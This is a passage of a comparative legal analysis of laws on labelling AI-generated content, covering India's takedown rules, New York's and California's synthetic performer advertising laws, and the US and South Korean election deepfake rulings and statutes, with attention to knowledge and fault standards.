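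Critics also complain that users cannot challenge a mistake, since the amendment creates no right to a notice or an appeal. Older provisions fill some of the gap. In an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government said users can appeal a platform's handling of a complaint to a Grievance Appellate Committee. Rule 4(8) of the 2021 rules also requires large platforms to notify users and hear objections when they remove certain content on their own initiative. But a platform has up to seven days to resolve an ordinary complaint, and by then footage of a real flood is of little use to people deciding which road to take.

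WITNESS worries that the three-hour limit encourages platforms "to remove first and review later". The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, makes the same objection in a statement carried by NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection* (2026). However, the three hours start only when a platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, not when a stranger complains. This protects someone who shares genuine flood footage from malicious neighbours, but an authorised official embarrassed by the footage could still send a notice.

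The government bases its case on the harm fakes do. The Millennium Post (2025) reported that the ministry, when it published the draft, warned that people could use "convincing falsehoods" to ruin reputations, sway elections and commit fraud. Digital India, a government programme, maintains that changes to the removal rule in 2025 had already made removals more transparent, proportionate and accountable. The argument for speed is strongest for sexual images made without consent, where WITNESS also wants fast removal. It also has some force for a fake flood, which does most of its damage early. Faster removal doesn't resolve the objection about detectors, because it leaves less time to check whether the software was right.

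### Challenges in court

The removal rule already faced a court challenge when the ministry shortened the time limit. On 4 February 2026, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani petitioned the Bombay High Court, according to Particle News' *Kunal Kamra, Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay High Court to Halt Sahyog Portal*. They want the court to shut down Sahyog, a government portal for sending removal notices to platforms, and to stop officials from using the amended rule 3(1)(d) while the case continues. They argue that the notices bypass section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which provides for notice, a hearing and reasoned orders. The three-hour limit is part of rule 3(1)(d), so if they win, the limit might apply only to court orders.

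Indian courts have suspended parts of the 2021 rules before. *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (April 2026), a Human Rights Watch piece criticising further proposed amendments, reports that the Supreme Court halted a planned government fact-checking unit in March 2024 and that other courts stayed requirements for digital news media.

Nanda questions whether the declaration system is compatible with Section 79, which protects platforms that do not select or modify what users send. A platform that screens every upload arguably does both. Rule 2(1B) is meant to reassure platforms that they can safely remove content, but a ministry's rule cannot override an Act of Parliament. If a court accepted this argument, a platform could lose its safe harbour whether or not it screens uploads.

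Removal totals mix honest mistakes with fraud and abuse, so they would be a poor measure of how the system treats unknowing sharers. It would be more useful to know how often a platform's check overturns a user's declaration that content is not AI-generated, and what then happens to the account. The amendment does not require platforms to publish this information.

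## New York and California: the same advertising duty with and without knowledge

New York's and California's advertising laws are the closest available comparison of a knowledge-based disclosure duty with a strict one. Both require businesses to label advertisements that feature a "synthetic performer", a digital figure that passes for a human being but isn't recognisable as any real person. New York penalises only people with actual knowledge that such a performer is in the advertisement, while California's law has no such condition.

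New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026. California's governor signed SB 1050 on 16 September, after the Assembly passed it 66 to 7 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026). The bill sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the previous year.

### What each law requires

The New York State Senate's *Section 396-B Advertisements* (2025) applies to anyone whose business deals in property or services and who "produces or creates" an advertisement for them. That person must conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer "where such person has actual knowledge".

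The law sets a penalty of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but it does not define what counts as one violation, as the law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out. An insurer that knowingly ran one unlabelled advertisement in 40 places might owe $1,000 or $196,000, depending on whether that counts as one violation or 40.

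In California, it will be unlawful "to create and cause to be published" an advertisement that prominently includes a synthetic performer without a clear and conspicuous label. While the bill was pending, *AI Actors, Real Penalties*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called the bill's standard "less forgiving" than New York's because it did not require actual knowledge. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), doesn't require it either.

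| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's knowledge | Actual knowledge required | Not mentioned |
| Figures covered | Made with generative AI or a "software algorithm" and intended to seem like a human performance | Made with generative AI and realistic in effect |
| Background figures | No exception | Covered only if they appear "prominently" |
| Audio-only advertisements | Exempt | Covered |
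| Wording of the label | Up to the advertiser | Must be close to one of two set phrases |
| Media that carry the advertisement | Exempt | No duty until served with a court order |
| Civil penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Time to correct after notice | None | None |

The two laws also differ on fault in how they define a synthetic performer. New York's definition depends on what the figure was "intended" to look like, while California's depends only on the impression the figure creates. An advertiser that ordered a stylised mannequin and received a convincing human could therefore argue that New York's law doesn't apply. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* advises advertisers to keep their briefs and prompts for this reason.

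California's "prominently" limit also narrows its duty. A performer counts as prominent if it demonstrates or illustrates the product in the foreground, delivers the narration or commercial message, or illustrates or reacts to that message. AI-made people walking past in the background of a car advertisement probably need no label, but they may need one if they turn and cheer when the narrator announces the price, because they are reacting to the message. The technology industry group TechNet complained about the breadth of this third category in its *Floor Alert* (2026).

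### Whether California's duty is really strict

SB 1050 treats a missing label as a violation of Section 17500, California's false advertising law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), that law normally applies to someone who knew or should have known that a statement was untrue or misleading. An advertiser could therefore argue that the same negligence test applies to a missing label.

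The wording of SB 1050 makes this argument weak. A violation of the labelling duty "constitutes" a violation of Section 17500, with no further proof needed of what the advertiser knew. Prosecutors can enforce the duty through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which courts consider wilfulness when setting the penalty. The better reading is that civil liability is strict and fault affects only the size of the penalty, but no court has ruled on this.

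Criminal liability is less clear. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1050 (Ashby)*, a violation is also a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both. A court might well require proof of some fault before sending an advertiser to jail. The bookseller in *Smith v. California* won because the local law required no proof of fault, although the Constitution protects advertisements less strongly than books.

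### Publishers, and time to correct

New York exempts newspapers, television networks, streaming services, billboards and other media that merely carry an advertisement. The exemption does not cover advertisements that a medium makes itself. In California, a medium must act only after someone serves it with a court order finding that the advertisement breaks the law or barring its creator from publishing it. The medium must then stop showing the advertisement and taking payment for it as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible. A complaint from a viewer or a rival company does not trigger this duty.

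New York's statute contains no five-day window for correcting a missing label, though law firms have disagreed about this. Reed Smith tells publishers that they have five days after receiving notice. Hilfer (2026), in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, describes a five-day window that lets the advertisement's creator avoid the penalty. The five days come from the original version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), which would have made media liable if they ignored a written notice. Legislators replaced that provision with the flat exemption before passing the bill.

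New York's lack of a grace period matters most to an advertiser that learns halfway through a campaign that its actor is AI-generated. The knowledge requirement protects the advertiser until then. Once its agency admits that the actor is AI-generated, the advertiser has actual knowledge and probably has to label or withdraw the advertisement at once. A viewer's guess that the actor looks artificial would not give the advertiser actual knowledge.

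Neither law covers the person who reposts the flood clip for no money, because that person isn't advertising anything and did not create the clip. Even an insurer could use a clip of an empty flooded street in an advertisement without a label in either state, because the clip contains no performer.

Suppose instead that the person reposts the insurer's advertisement, which features an AI actor. New York still imposes no duty. California's definition of an "advertising medium" includes anyone who distributes an audiovisual advertisement to consumers, which might cover the repost. But the person would have to remove the advertisement only after receiving a court order, and by then would know about the missing label.

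### An agency that does not tell its client

Suppose the insurer hires an agency to make a video advertisement for flood insurance. The agency uses AI to generate a homeowner who stands in a flooded kitchen and describes making a claim. It does not tell the insurer that it used AI. The insurer approves the video, the agency places it on a local news site, and nobody adds a label disclosing that the homeowner is AI-generated.

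| | New York | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Not liable, unless a court attributes the agency's knowledge to it | Probably liable | No duty if it had no control over whether or how the agency used AI |
| Agency | Disputed | Liable | Must label the video |
| News site | Exempt | No duty until served with a court order | No duty |

New York's duty applies to a business that creates an advertisement for property or services it deals in, so it is unclear whether the agency is covered. Croke Fairchild takes this to mean the company whose products are being advertised, which would exclude the agency because the video promotes insurance, not advertising services. Manatt's *New York Synthetic Performer Law* treats agencies as covered, and ArentFox Schiff thinks they could be. If Croke Fairchild is right, viewers have seen an unlabelled AI actor without anyone breaking the law, because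 the duty falls only on the insurer, and only the agency knew about the actor.

The original bill would have closed this gap because it also counted the knowledge of an advertiser's "agent or employee", and an agency acting for the insurer could have been its agent. The enacted version dropped those words, so an enforcer who wanted to attribute the agency's knowledge to the insurer would have to rely on general legal principles. The change also leaves it unclear whether a company "knows" what only a junior designer in its marketing department knows.

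In California the insurer's ignorance is no defence, but the insurer could argue that it did not "create" the video. An early version of SB 1050 covered anyone who used a synthetic performer or caused someone else to use one. The final version covers only someone who creates the advertisement and causes its publication, and the insurer could say that the agency did both. But the insurer ordered, approved and paid for the video, and companies often create advertisements through agencies. The Senate committee presented the amendments as a response to concerns about the bill's scope and about publishers' liability, not as a way to excuse brands. The insurer is therefore probably liable, though this depends on how courts read "create".

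The EU avoids much of this difficulty by placing the duty on the agency, which already knows about the actor. This puts no pressure on the insurer to ask.

### What the insurer gains by asking

If the insurer asks the agency whether the homeowner is real and the agency truthfully says no, the insurer has actual knowledge. In New York, it must then label the video or replace the actor. An insurer that never asks can keep running the video without a label. Croke Fairchild warns that careful records of how a company made an advertisement "can supply the very knowledge that triggers the obligation". The firm still recommends keeping records, because they help a company show good faith and claim exemptions.

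Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agency used an AI actor, and that a label or a new shoot would cost $8,000. Asking then costs it $800 on average. Not asking costs nothing in New York, but in California, if prosecutors catch one in five unlabelled advertisements, it costs an average of 2 percent of the penalty a court would impose. Asking is cheaper in California only if that penalty is more than $40,000, the maximum for 16 violations at $2,500 each.

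If a court treated the whole campaign as one violation, the insurer's expected penalty would be at most $50, and it would have no financial reason to ask even under strict liability. If the court counted each showing separately, the insurer would have a very strong reason. How courts count violations could therefore affect behaviour as much as the fault standard does. (The example ignores bad publicity and the cost of having to withdraw the video.)

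An insurer that doesn't ask about AI also takes more risk in New York than these figures suggest. If it pays for one actor and receives a video with twelve, it has good reason to suspect AI. A court might treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, as the Model Penal Code sometimes does, although the New York law doesn't address the point. Hilfer doubts that a brand can "turn a blind eye" to its vendors, and Croke Fairchild calls deliberate ignorance a poor position in litigation. The knowledge requirement best protects an insurer that has no reason to suspect AI and is therefore least at fault.

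### Warranties and indemnities

A contract can give the insurer some of the information it lacks. The agency might warrant that the video contains no synthetic performer, or promise to identify any that it uses. It might also agree to indemnify the insurer, which means repaying it for penalties and legal costs. In California, the insurer remains liable to the state despite these promises. But it can pass the cost on to the agency, and an agency that expects to pay has a reason to tell the truth. The arrangement fails if the agency is too small to pay or has gone out of business.

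Law firms recommend similar contract terms for both states. In *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, Jablon and Malouf (2026) advise companies to keep a searchable inventory of digital assets and to obtain warranties and indemnities from vendors, including influencers. Hilfer, Reed Smith and Croke Fairchild gave similar contract advice for New York, and did not tell clients to avoid asking vendors about AI use, even though a brand that does not know about it has a defence there.

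This suggests that, under the actual-knowledge standard, ignorance may protect advertisers less in practice than in theory. National advertisers have to plan for the stricter states anyway, and silence is risky because it is unsettled whose knowledge counts. But law firms tend to recommend caution, and a small company without a lawyer may never see their advice. None of the law firms measured how many brands now question their agencies.

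Contracts designed for California can also create duties in the EU. An insurer that requires its agency to get approval for every AI actor gains some control over whether and how the agency uses AI. That control might make the insurer a deployer, with a labelling duty it would not have had if it had left the choice to the agency. A clause that only requires the agency to report AI use is less likely to have this effect.

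Just before the New York law took effect, Mon (2026) reported in *NY "Synthetic Performer" Law Goes into Effect* that many companies planned to label AI-made extras and even isolated body parts, such as a hand modelling a watch. The advertising platform RollWorks' *New York* offers customers ready-made labels, including "No Humans Used (or harmed) in this Ad. AI Generated".

These companies were being cautious about what the law covers, not about what they knew. The knowledge requirement does not protect an advertiser that knows a hand is AI-made but wrongly decides that it is not a performer. A knowledge-based law with vague definitions can therefore still lead to too many labels. California's prominence test might reduce labels on extras, but it gives advertisers another borderline judgement to make, with no defence for honest mistakes.

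### The union's case and the industry's objections

SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and other performers, sponsored SB 1050. In a letter quoted in both California committee analyses, it argued that "people deserve to know who is selling to them". It also said that disclosure would protect performers by giving advertisers and consumers a clear choice about replacing them with synthetic ones. Both arguments apply whether or not the brand knew about the AI actor. However, like Fisher's case for labelling realistic images, they support requiring a label more directly than they support penalizing a brand that was not at fault.

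The Senate committee thought the law would probably survive a constitutional challenge. US states can generally require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information that prevents confusion, and the committee suggested that a synthetic performer's flawless appearance can be inherently deceptive. It added that some customers may want to know whether a company hires human actors. The second reason seems stronger, because many advertisements already show people who look flawless.

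A coalition led by TechNet objected that the bill required labels even when nobody was misled about the product. It proposed limiting the duty to advertisements likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim, arguing that labels would otherwise become so common that people would ignore them. The advertising lawyer Robert Freund made a related point about New York's law in Net Influencer's *New York AI disclosure law draws first complaints*, questioning whether anyone is harmed by thinking a synthetic person is real. The objection has some force for an AI-made hand holding a watch, but much less for the homeowner in the flooded kitchen, whose story of making a claim could persuade people to buy the policy.

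According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), the coalition wanted enforcement to include 30 days to correct inadvertent errors, protection for businesses that had documented a reasonable good-faith decision not to label, and a $25,000 cap on civil penalties. It warned that penalties might otherwise accumulate each time an online advertisement was shown. The coalition did not ask for New York's actual-knowledge test.

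Legislators added the prominence limit and an exemption for accessibility features, but none of these three protections. The 30-day period would have helped the unknowing insurer most, since it could have fixed the label after learning about the actor. But it would also have weakened the incentive to ask beforehand, because an advertiser could wait for a notice and then correct the video without paying anything. The cap would have weakened that incentive too in the earlier example, where asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is above $40,000.

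### Who can sue, and the first complaints

New York's law gives consumers no right to sue and names no enforcement authority, but lawyers expect the state attorney general to enforce it. Consumers may still try to sue over a missing label under the state's general deceptive practices law, according to the National Law Review.

In California, the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek civil penalties. A private person can sue only after losing money because of the violation, and can obtain only repayment and a court order to stop the violation. TechNet fears frivolous lawsuits over whether a label was conspicuous enough, while the Assembly committee expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases. The committee seems more likely to be right about the flood insurance video, since a customer who received the promised coverage would struggle to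 show that the AI actor had cost them money.

New York's attorney general has received complaints from the public, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Net Influencer summarised in September. The summary mentioned no fines. At the end of August, Croke Fairchild knew of no official guidance on the law and no major lawsuit challenging it. Hawaii enacted a nearly identical law in July.

The first contested case in New York may show what evidence proves actual knowledge, and whether an agency's knowledge counts against its client. Complaints alone can't prove actual knowledge, because a viewer who spots an unlabelled AI actor can't tell whether the company behind the advertisement knew the actor was AI-generated.

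## Election deepfake laws: knowledge requirements and free speech

A federal judge struck down California's AB 2839 even though it required more proof of fault than New York's advertising law does. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. It covered deceptive images, video and audio about elections, but only when someone distributed them "with malice, knowingly", as quoted in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). The statute defined malice as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth, which is essentially the test *New York Times v. Sullivan* set for libel claims by public officials.

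The flood clip shows no candidate, so election laws don't normally cover it. Suppose instead that a stranger uses AI to make a realistic video of a candidate for governor promising a donor that she will close rural hospitals. A month before the vote, somebody reposts the video without a label. That person neither knew nor suspected that it was false, so AB 2839 did not make them liable. The law failed because of what it restricted and what it forced people to say, and protecting honest mistakes did not resolve either objection.

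### What AB 2839 covered

The law applied to "materially deceptive" content, meaning media digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. It banned distributing such content if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Parallel rules covered fakes of officials, voting machines, ballots and polling places that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result. The restrictions began 120 days before an election and, except for fakes of candidates, lasted until 60 days after it.

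Satire and parody needed a label stating that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. Candidates who posted deepfakes of themselves also had to label them.

Anyone who received the content could sue the distributor for damages and legal fees, and seek a court order to stop the distribution. They could also sue anyone who had merely republished it. The person who unknowingly shared the hospital video should have won such a case, but any viewer could have sued, and the sharer would have had to find a lawyer.

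### The October 2024 injunction

The law's first challenger was Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire online as "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he combined a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI-generated imitation of her voice, in which she appeared to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk shared the video on X, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Newsom replied that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bill.

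Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 two weeks later. California had argued that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Mendez replied that it required only a reasonable likelihood of harm, and that damage to someone's "electoral prospects" was far too vague to resemble the injuries in defamation law. He suggested that an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout might count as undermining confidence in an election.

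Mendez went further and held that even a law confined to knowing, harmful falsehoods would restrict protected speech, citing *Sullivan* for the rule that the Constitution protects deliberate lies about the government. That stretches *Sullivan*, which bars libel claims on behalf of the government itself but lets individual officials recover damages for knowing or reckless lies about them. A fake recording of a candidate is about an individual. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) supports Mendez better, because the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor on the ground that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection.

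Mendez also objected to the label required on satire, because letters of the required size would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video. But he thought a narrower labelling rule might be constitutional, and he left one part of AB 2839 in force, the requirement that audio recordings include a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes.

### The August 2025 judgment

The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the lawyer and commentator Kelly Chang Rickert joined the case before Mendez gave his final ruling. That ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), starts with the distinctions AB 2839 drew between kinds of speech and kinds of speaker.

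The law discriminated by content because it applied only to false depictions of certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It also discriminated by viewpoint because it prohibited only depictions that could harm a candidate's prospects, so a fake video that made her look corrupt was unlawful, but an equally fake video of her rescuing a child was not. And it treated speakers differently because candidates and broadcasters could distribute deceptive content with a disclaimer when others could not.

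Each of these distinctions triggers strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that its law is the least restrictive way to serve that interest. California met the first requirement. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, citing the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary.

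California failed the second half. Mendez listed several ways to do the job with less damage to speech:

- People can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.
- The state could ban only lies that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting, or lies about when, where and how to vote.
- It could let only the candidates whom a falsehood harmed bring a claim.
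- It could rely on fact-checking and replies, including X's Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts.

Some of these alternatives are weaker than the judgment acknowledges. A defamation suit over the hospital video would finish long after the election. California's expert testified that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for the government to counter, and a correction published two days after the vote comes too late to inform voters. But the state had the burden of proof. An expert for the challengers said Community Notes was already working at scale, and Mendez found that California had offered no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail.

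Both sides had little evidence on how much political deepfakes change minds. Mendez accepted research showing that they can influence voters. The Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed in the later appeal over California's platform law, cites an expert for the challengers who reviewed studies and found small or statistically insignificant effects on beliefs and attitudes. According to the brief, California's expert conceded that research was limited.

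The judgment is stricter on labels than the injunction was. California compared its disclaimer to the notices that name the sponsor in campaign advertising, which courts review more leniently. Mendez rejected the comparison because satirists are making creative work, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California then offered to drop the rule on letter size. Mendez refused this too because, with the rest of the law gone, satire and candidates' own deepfakes would have needed a label but serious attempts to deceive voters would not. He struck down the audio rule that had survived in 2024 for a similar reason.

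He also found the law unconstitutionally vague. Whether a fake video harms a candidate depends on who watches it. A clip of a candidate calling for open borders might lose her some votes and win her others. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position.

The final injunction is narrower than the first because it protects only the named challengers from California's enforcement of AB 2839. Anyone else would have to raise the same arguments in a new case, although they could rely on a detailed ruling.

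### Why the fault standard did not save the law

The malice requirement protected people who were fooled, but Kohls had made the video and knew that Harris had never spoken those words. Satirists always know that their content is false, so a rule against knowingly distributing falsehoods applies to them but exempts a person who mistakes the satire for news.

Libel law avoids this result because a claimant must prove not only fault but also a false statement that reasonable people would take as fact and, normally, injury to someone's reputation. AB 2839 adopted the fault standard from *Sullivan* but not these other requirements. A video had only to look authentic, so it could break the law without misleading anyone.

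Requiring intent to deceive, the strictest mental-state requirement, would not have helped the law either. California described its targets as people who meant to deceive and manipulate voters, but Mendez answered that such an intent is not enough to take speech outside the First Amendment. The law would also have remained vague, because knowing that a clip is AI-made does not help its distributor predict what will harm a candidate's prospects.

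The fault standard still matters. Without it, AB 2839 would have had the defect of the bookshop ordinance in *Smith v. California* as well as its own, and the person who reposted the hospital video in good faith would have owed damages. A state that wants to penalise election deepfakes probably needs a fault requirement, but it must also define the harm narrowly and require a label that leaves room for the speaker's message.

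### AB 2655 and Section 230

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 2655, on the same day. It applied to online platforms with at least a million users in California. It required them to give users a way to report deceptive election content, respond to reports within 36 hours, remove the most serious content within 72 hours of a report, and label other fakes. If a platform did not comply, candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to order it to do so.

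This law failed because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Fault played no part in the outcome, and neither, so far, has the First Amendment. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), Mendez reasoned that taking content down is something publishers do, and that adding a label resembles editing because it changes how a post appears. The reporting system failed too, both because it existed to serve those two duties and because it conflicted with a separate part of Section 230 that protects services when they give users tools for restricting content.

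In the EU and India, a platform can lose its safe harbour once it knows about unlawful content. Section 230 generally protects an American platform even after it knows. Someone who reports the hospital video to X with proof that it is fake may persuade the company to label it, but a state cannot easily force the company to.

The practical objections would matter even without Section 230. Rumble, a video site that joined the challenge, receives about 12,000 hours of new video every day and reviews content by hand. For each reported clip, it would have had to find out whether the candidate had really said the words, in a year when the law covered at least 866 candidates. AB 2655 set no penalty for removing too much. Mendez concluded that platforms would censor too much to avoid liability, and Indian platforms face the same incentive.

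Mendez entered judgment for X Corp. and Rumble on 20 August 2025. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service that Section 230 protects, so he did not decide the free speech claims. California appealed on 19 September. The appeal, No. 25-6138, concerns AB 2655, not AB 2839. The state argues that its law leaves platforms no editorial choice, and that a platform merely obeying a legal duty is not acting as a publisher. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids the state from imposing its own choice about what to remove. X Corp.'s argument seems stronger. If a requirement to remove posts fell outside Section 230 just because it was a legal duty, any state could avoid Section 230 by passing a law.

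California filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026 and the challengers filed theirs on 11 March, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Later that month, Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X Corp., counted eleven briefs from outside groups supporting the challengers. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by then. If it reverses, California's promise not to enforce the law lapses and the free speech claims are revived.

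### Minnesota's law is still in force

Minnesota's election statute bans the deepfake outright, so it is not strictly a disclosure law. Since 2024, the offence has required at least reckless disregard. Unlike AB 2839, the statute has no special rule for labelled satire.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued over Minnesota's law ten days after the California case began. The trial judge refused to suspend the law. She held that Kohls had no standing because the law did not threaten him, since nobody would reasonably mistake videos he labelled as parody for real speech. Mendez later found that California's AB 2839 did cover such videos. In Minnesota, therefore, a satirist's voluntary label may be enough to take a video outside the offence.

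The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026. The court thought Franson had undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The law therefore stays enforceable, but the ruling does not settle whether it is constitutional.

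An earlier Eighth Circuit decision, *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), is a bad sign for Minnesota. The court struck down the state's ban on knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions. That ban had almost the same fault standard as the deepfake law, but the court still held that the state could have relied on rebuttal. Minnesota can answer that a deepfake does more than make a false claim, since it shows a real person saying something they never said and is harder to rebut. The distinction is reasonable, though Mendez gave it little weight in California.

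X Corp. brought its own challenge to Minnesota's law in April 2025, relying partly on Section 230 and arguing that the law could expose a platform to criminal penalties for what its users post. Kohls knows what he has made, whereas a platform has to judge quickly whether strangers' videos are fake. For a platform, "reckless disregard" could come to mean ignoring a complaint.

The Minnesota case also included an example of unknowing sharing. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, filed a declaration for the state that cited articles that did not exist. He had drafted it with help from ChatGPT and had not noticed the false citations. The judge accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone but still excluded the declaration.

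### Hawaii and Montana in 2026

Hawaii's law came closer to a true disclosure duty, because it allowed deceptive AI content that carried a prominent disclaimer that the media was manipulated and the events did not occur. The restrictions ran from February to November in every election year, and violators risked fines and jail. A federal judge ruled against the law at the end of January 2026, in another case brought by The Babylon Bee. According to The Washington Times (2026), the judge held that Hawaii had less restrictive ways to protect elections and had not shown that one of them, improving people's digital and political literacy, would be inadequate.

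Montana's law is similar but covers a shorter period. It applies for 60 days before an election and exempts content that discloses the use of AI, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. The title of the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* lists injunctions, actual damages, punitive damages and penalties among the consequences.

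The dispute there was over leaflets mailed by a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former legislator. Their AI-generated pictures showed some state legislators holding pride flags and wearing badges with their preferred pronouns, to represent bills they had supported, and another pumping ten-dollar notes out of a petrol pump, to represent support for a fuel tax. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) reports that candidates and their allies complained to the state's election regulator. One complainant, Carlson, told the Daily Montanan that "the mailer was false and the sender broke the law".

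Bartel and the committee sued in May 2026. The evening before a court hearing in August, the regulator filed a declaration accepting that the leaflets were satire and saying he would dismiss all three complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The committee needed lawyers and a federal lawsuit to get the regulator to acknowledge that it had done nothing unlawful. A knowledge requirement could not have prevented this, because the committee knew that the pictures were AI-generated.

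In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (Charles, 2026) describes the measure she blocked as a ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements. The Hawaii and Montana laws both failed in court despite their exceptions for labelled content.

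### Which labels have survived

In these four states, no court has upheld a duty to label election deepfakes after fully considering it. Most such laws remain in force because no challenge to them has reached judgment. More than two dozen states regulate election deepfakes, and many require only a disclaimer.

The labeling requirements with the strongest record in court are older and do not concern AI. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld a requirement that political advertisements name whoever paid for them. In *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to block Alaska's donor disclosure rules, including those requiring notices in advertisements. Judge Mendez applied the *Helzer* test when he temporarily left the audio rule in AB 2839 in effect.

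AB 2355, a second California law on AI in elections, fits this pattern better. It requires political committees that use AI to generate or substantially alter an advertisement to say so in the advertisement. It applies to organisations that already file reports with the state, regardless of whether the advertisement hurts or helps a candidate. Kohls did not challenge it.

A rule requiring a short notice on paid advertising by registered committees therefore has the best chance in court. It does not discriminate by viewpoint or apply to ordinary satirists, and courts are used to reviewing rules of this type. It would not cover the hospital video, however, because neither the stranger who made it nor the person who reposted it is a political committee. Commercial advertisers have even less free speech protection, so the laws on synthetic performers are easier to defend in court than AB 2839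 was, whatever fault standard they use.

### South Korea bans first and labels earlier

South Korea bans the use of deepfakes in campaigning before an election, while American courts have blocked similar bans in several states. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, which took effect in January 2024, covers sounds, images and video made with AI or similar technology that are hard to distinguish from reality. From 90 days before an election until polling day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post such content for election campaigning. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, this period began on 5 March.

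The ban applies even to labeled content. For example, a candidate may not campaign with a clearly marked AI copy of himself during the 90 days. Before that period, he may use one if he labels it as virtual content made with AI.

The rule treats flattering and hostile deepfakes alike, so it would avoid Mendez's objection to viewpoint discrimination. It would fail his other tests by a wide margin because it bans even labelled satire meant to campaign.

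Breaking the ban can lead to up to seven years in prison or a fine of between 10 million and 50 million won. Before the ban period, leaving off a label can lead to an administrative fine of up to 10 million won. The Act sets harsher penalties for using an unlabelled deepfake to spread falsehoods about a candidate.

The only state of mind Article 82-8 mentions is the purpose of campaigning, and the Act does not treat simply expressing an opinion about an election as campaigning. The knowledge requirement comes from Article 13 of the Criminal Act, under which a person who is unaware of the facts that make up an offence is not guilty unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 82-8 contains no such exception, so someone who campaigns with the hospital video while sincerely believing it to be real should not be guilty of breaking the ban. Someone who thinks it may well be fake and accepts that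 risk could be guilty, because Korean courts count this state of mind, which is close to recklessness, as a form of intent.

The administrative fine has a lower fault requirement. South Korea's general statute on such fines bars them only if the person acted neither intentionally nor negligently, so someone who carelessly shared a deepfake without a label could probably be fined.

| Rule | Reposts the hospital video to hurt the candidate, knowing that it is AI-made | Reposts it in good faith |
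|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839, as written | Liable to anyone who received it | Not liable, but any recipient could sue |
| Minnesota, during the restricted period | Commits a crime | Commits no crime |
| South Korea, last 90 days | Commits a crime, even with a label | Commits no crime, but can lose the post |
| South Korea, before that | Can be fined if there is no label | Can be fined only if campaigning and careless |

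In South Korea, the National Election Commission can require a platform to delete content that breaks the Act, and it does not have to prove anyone's state of mind first. The person who reposted the hospital video in good faith would most likely have the post deleted and face no further action.

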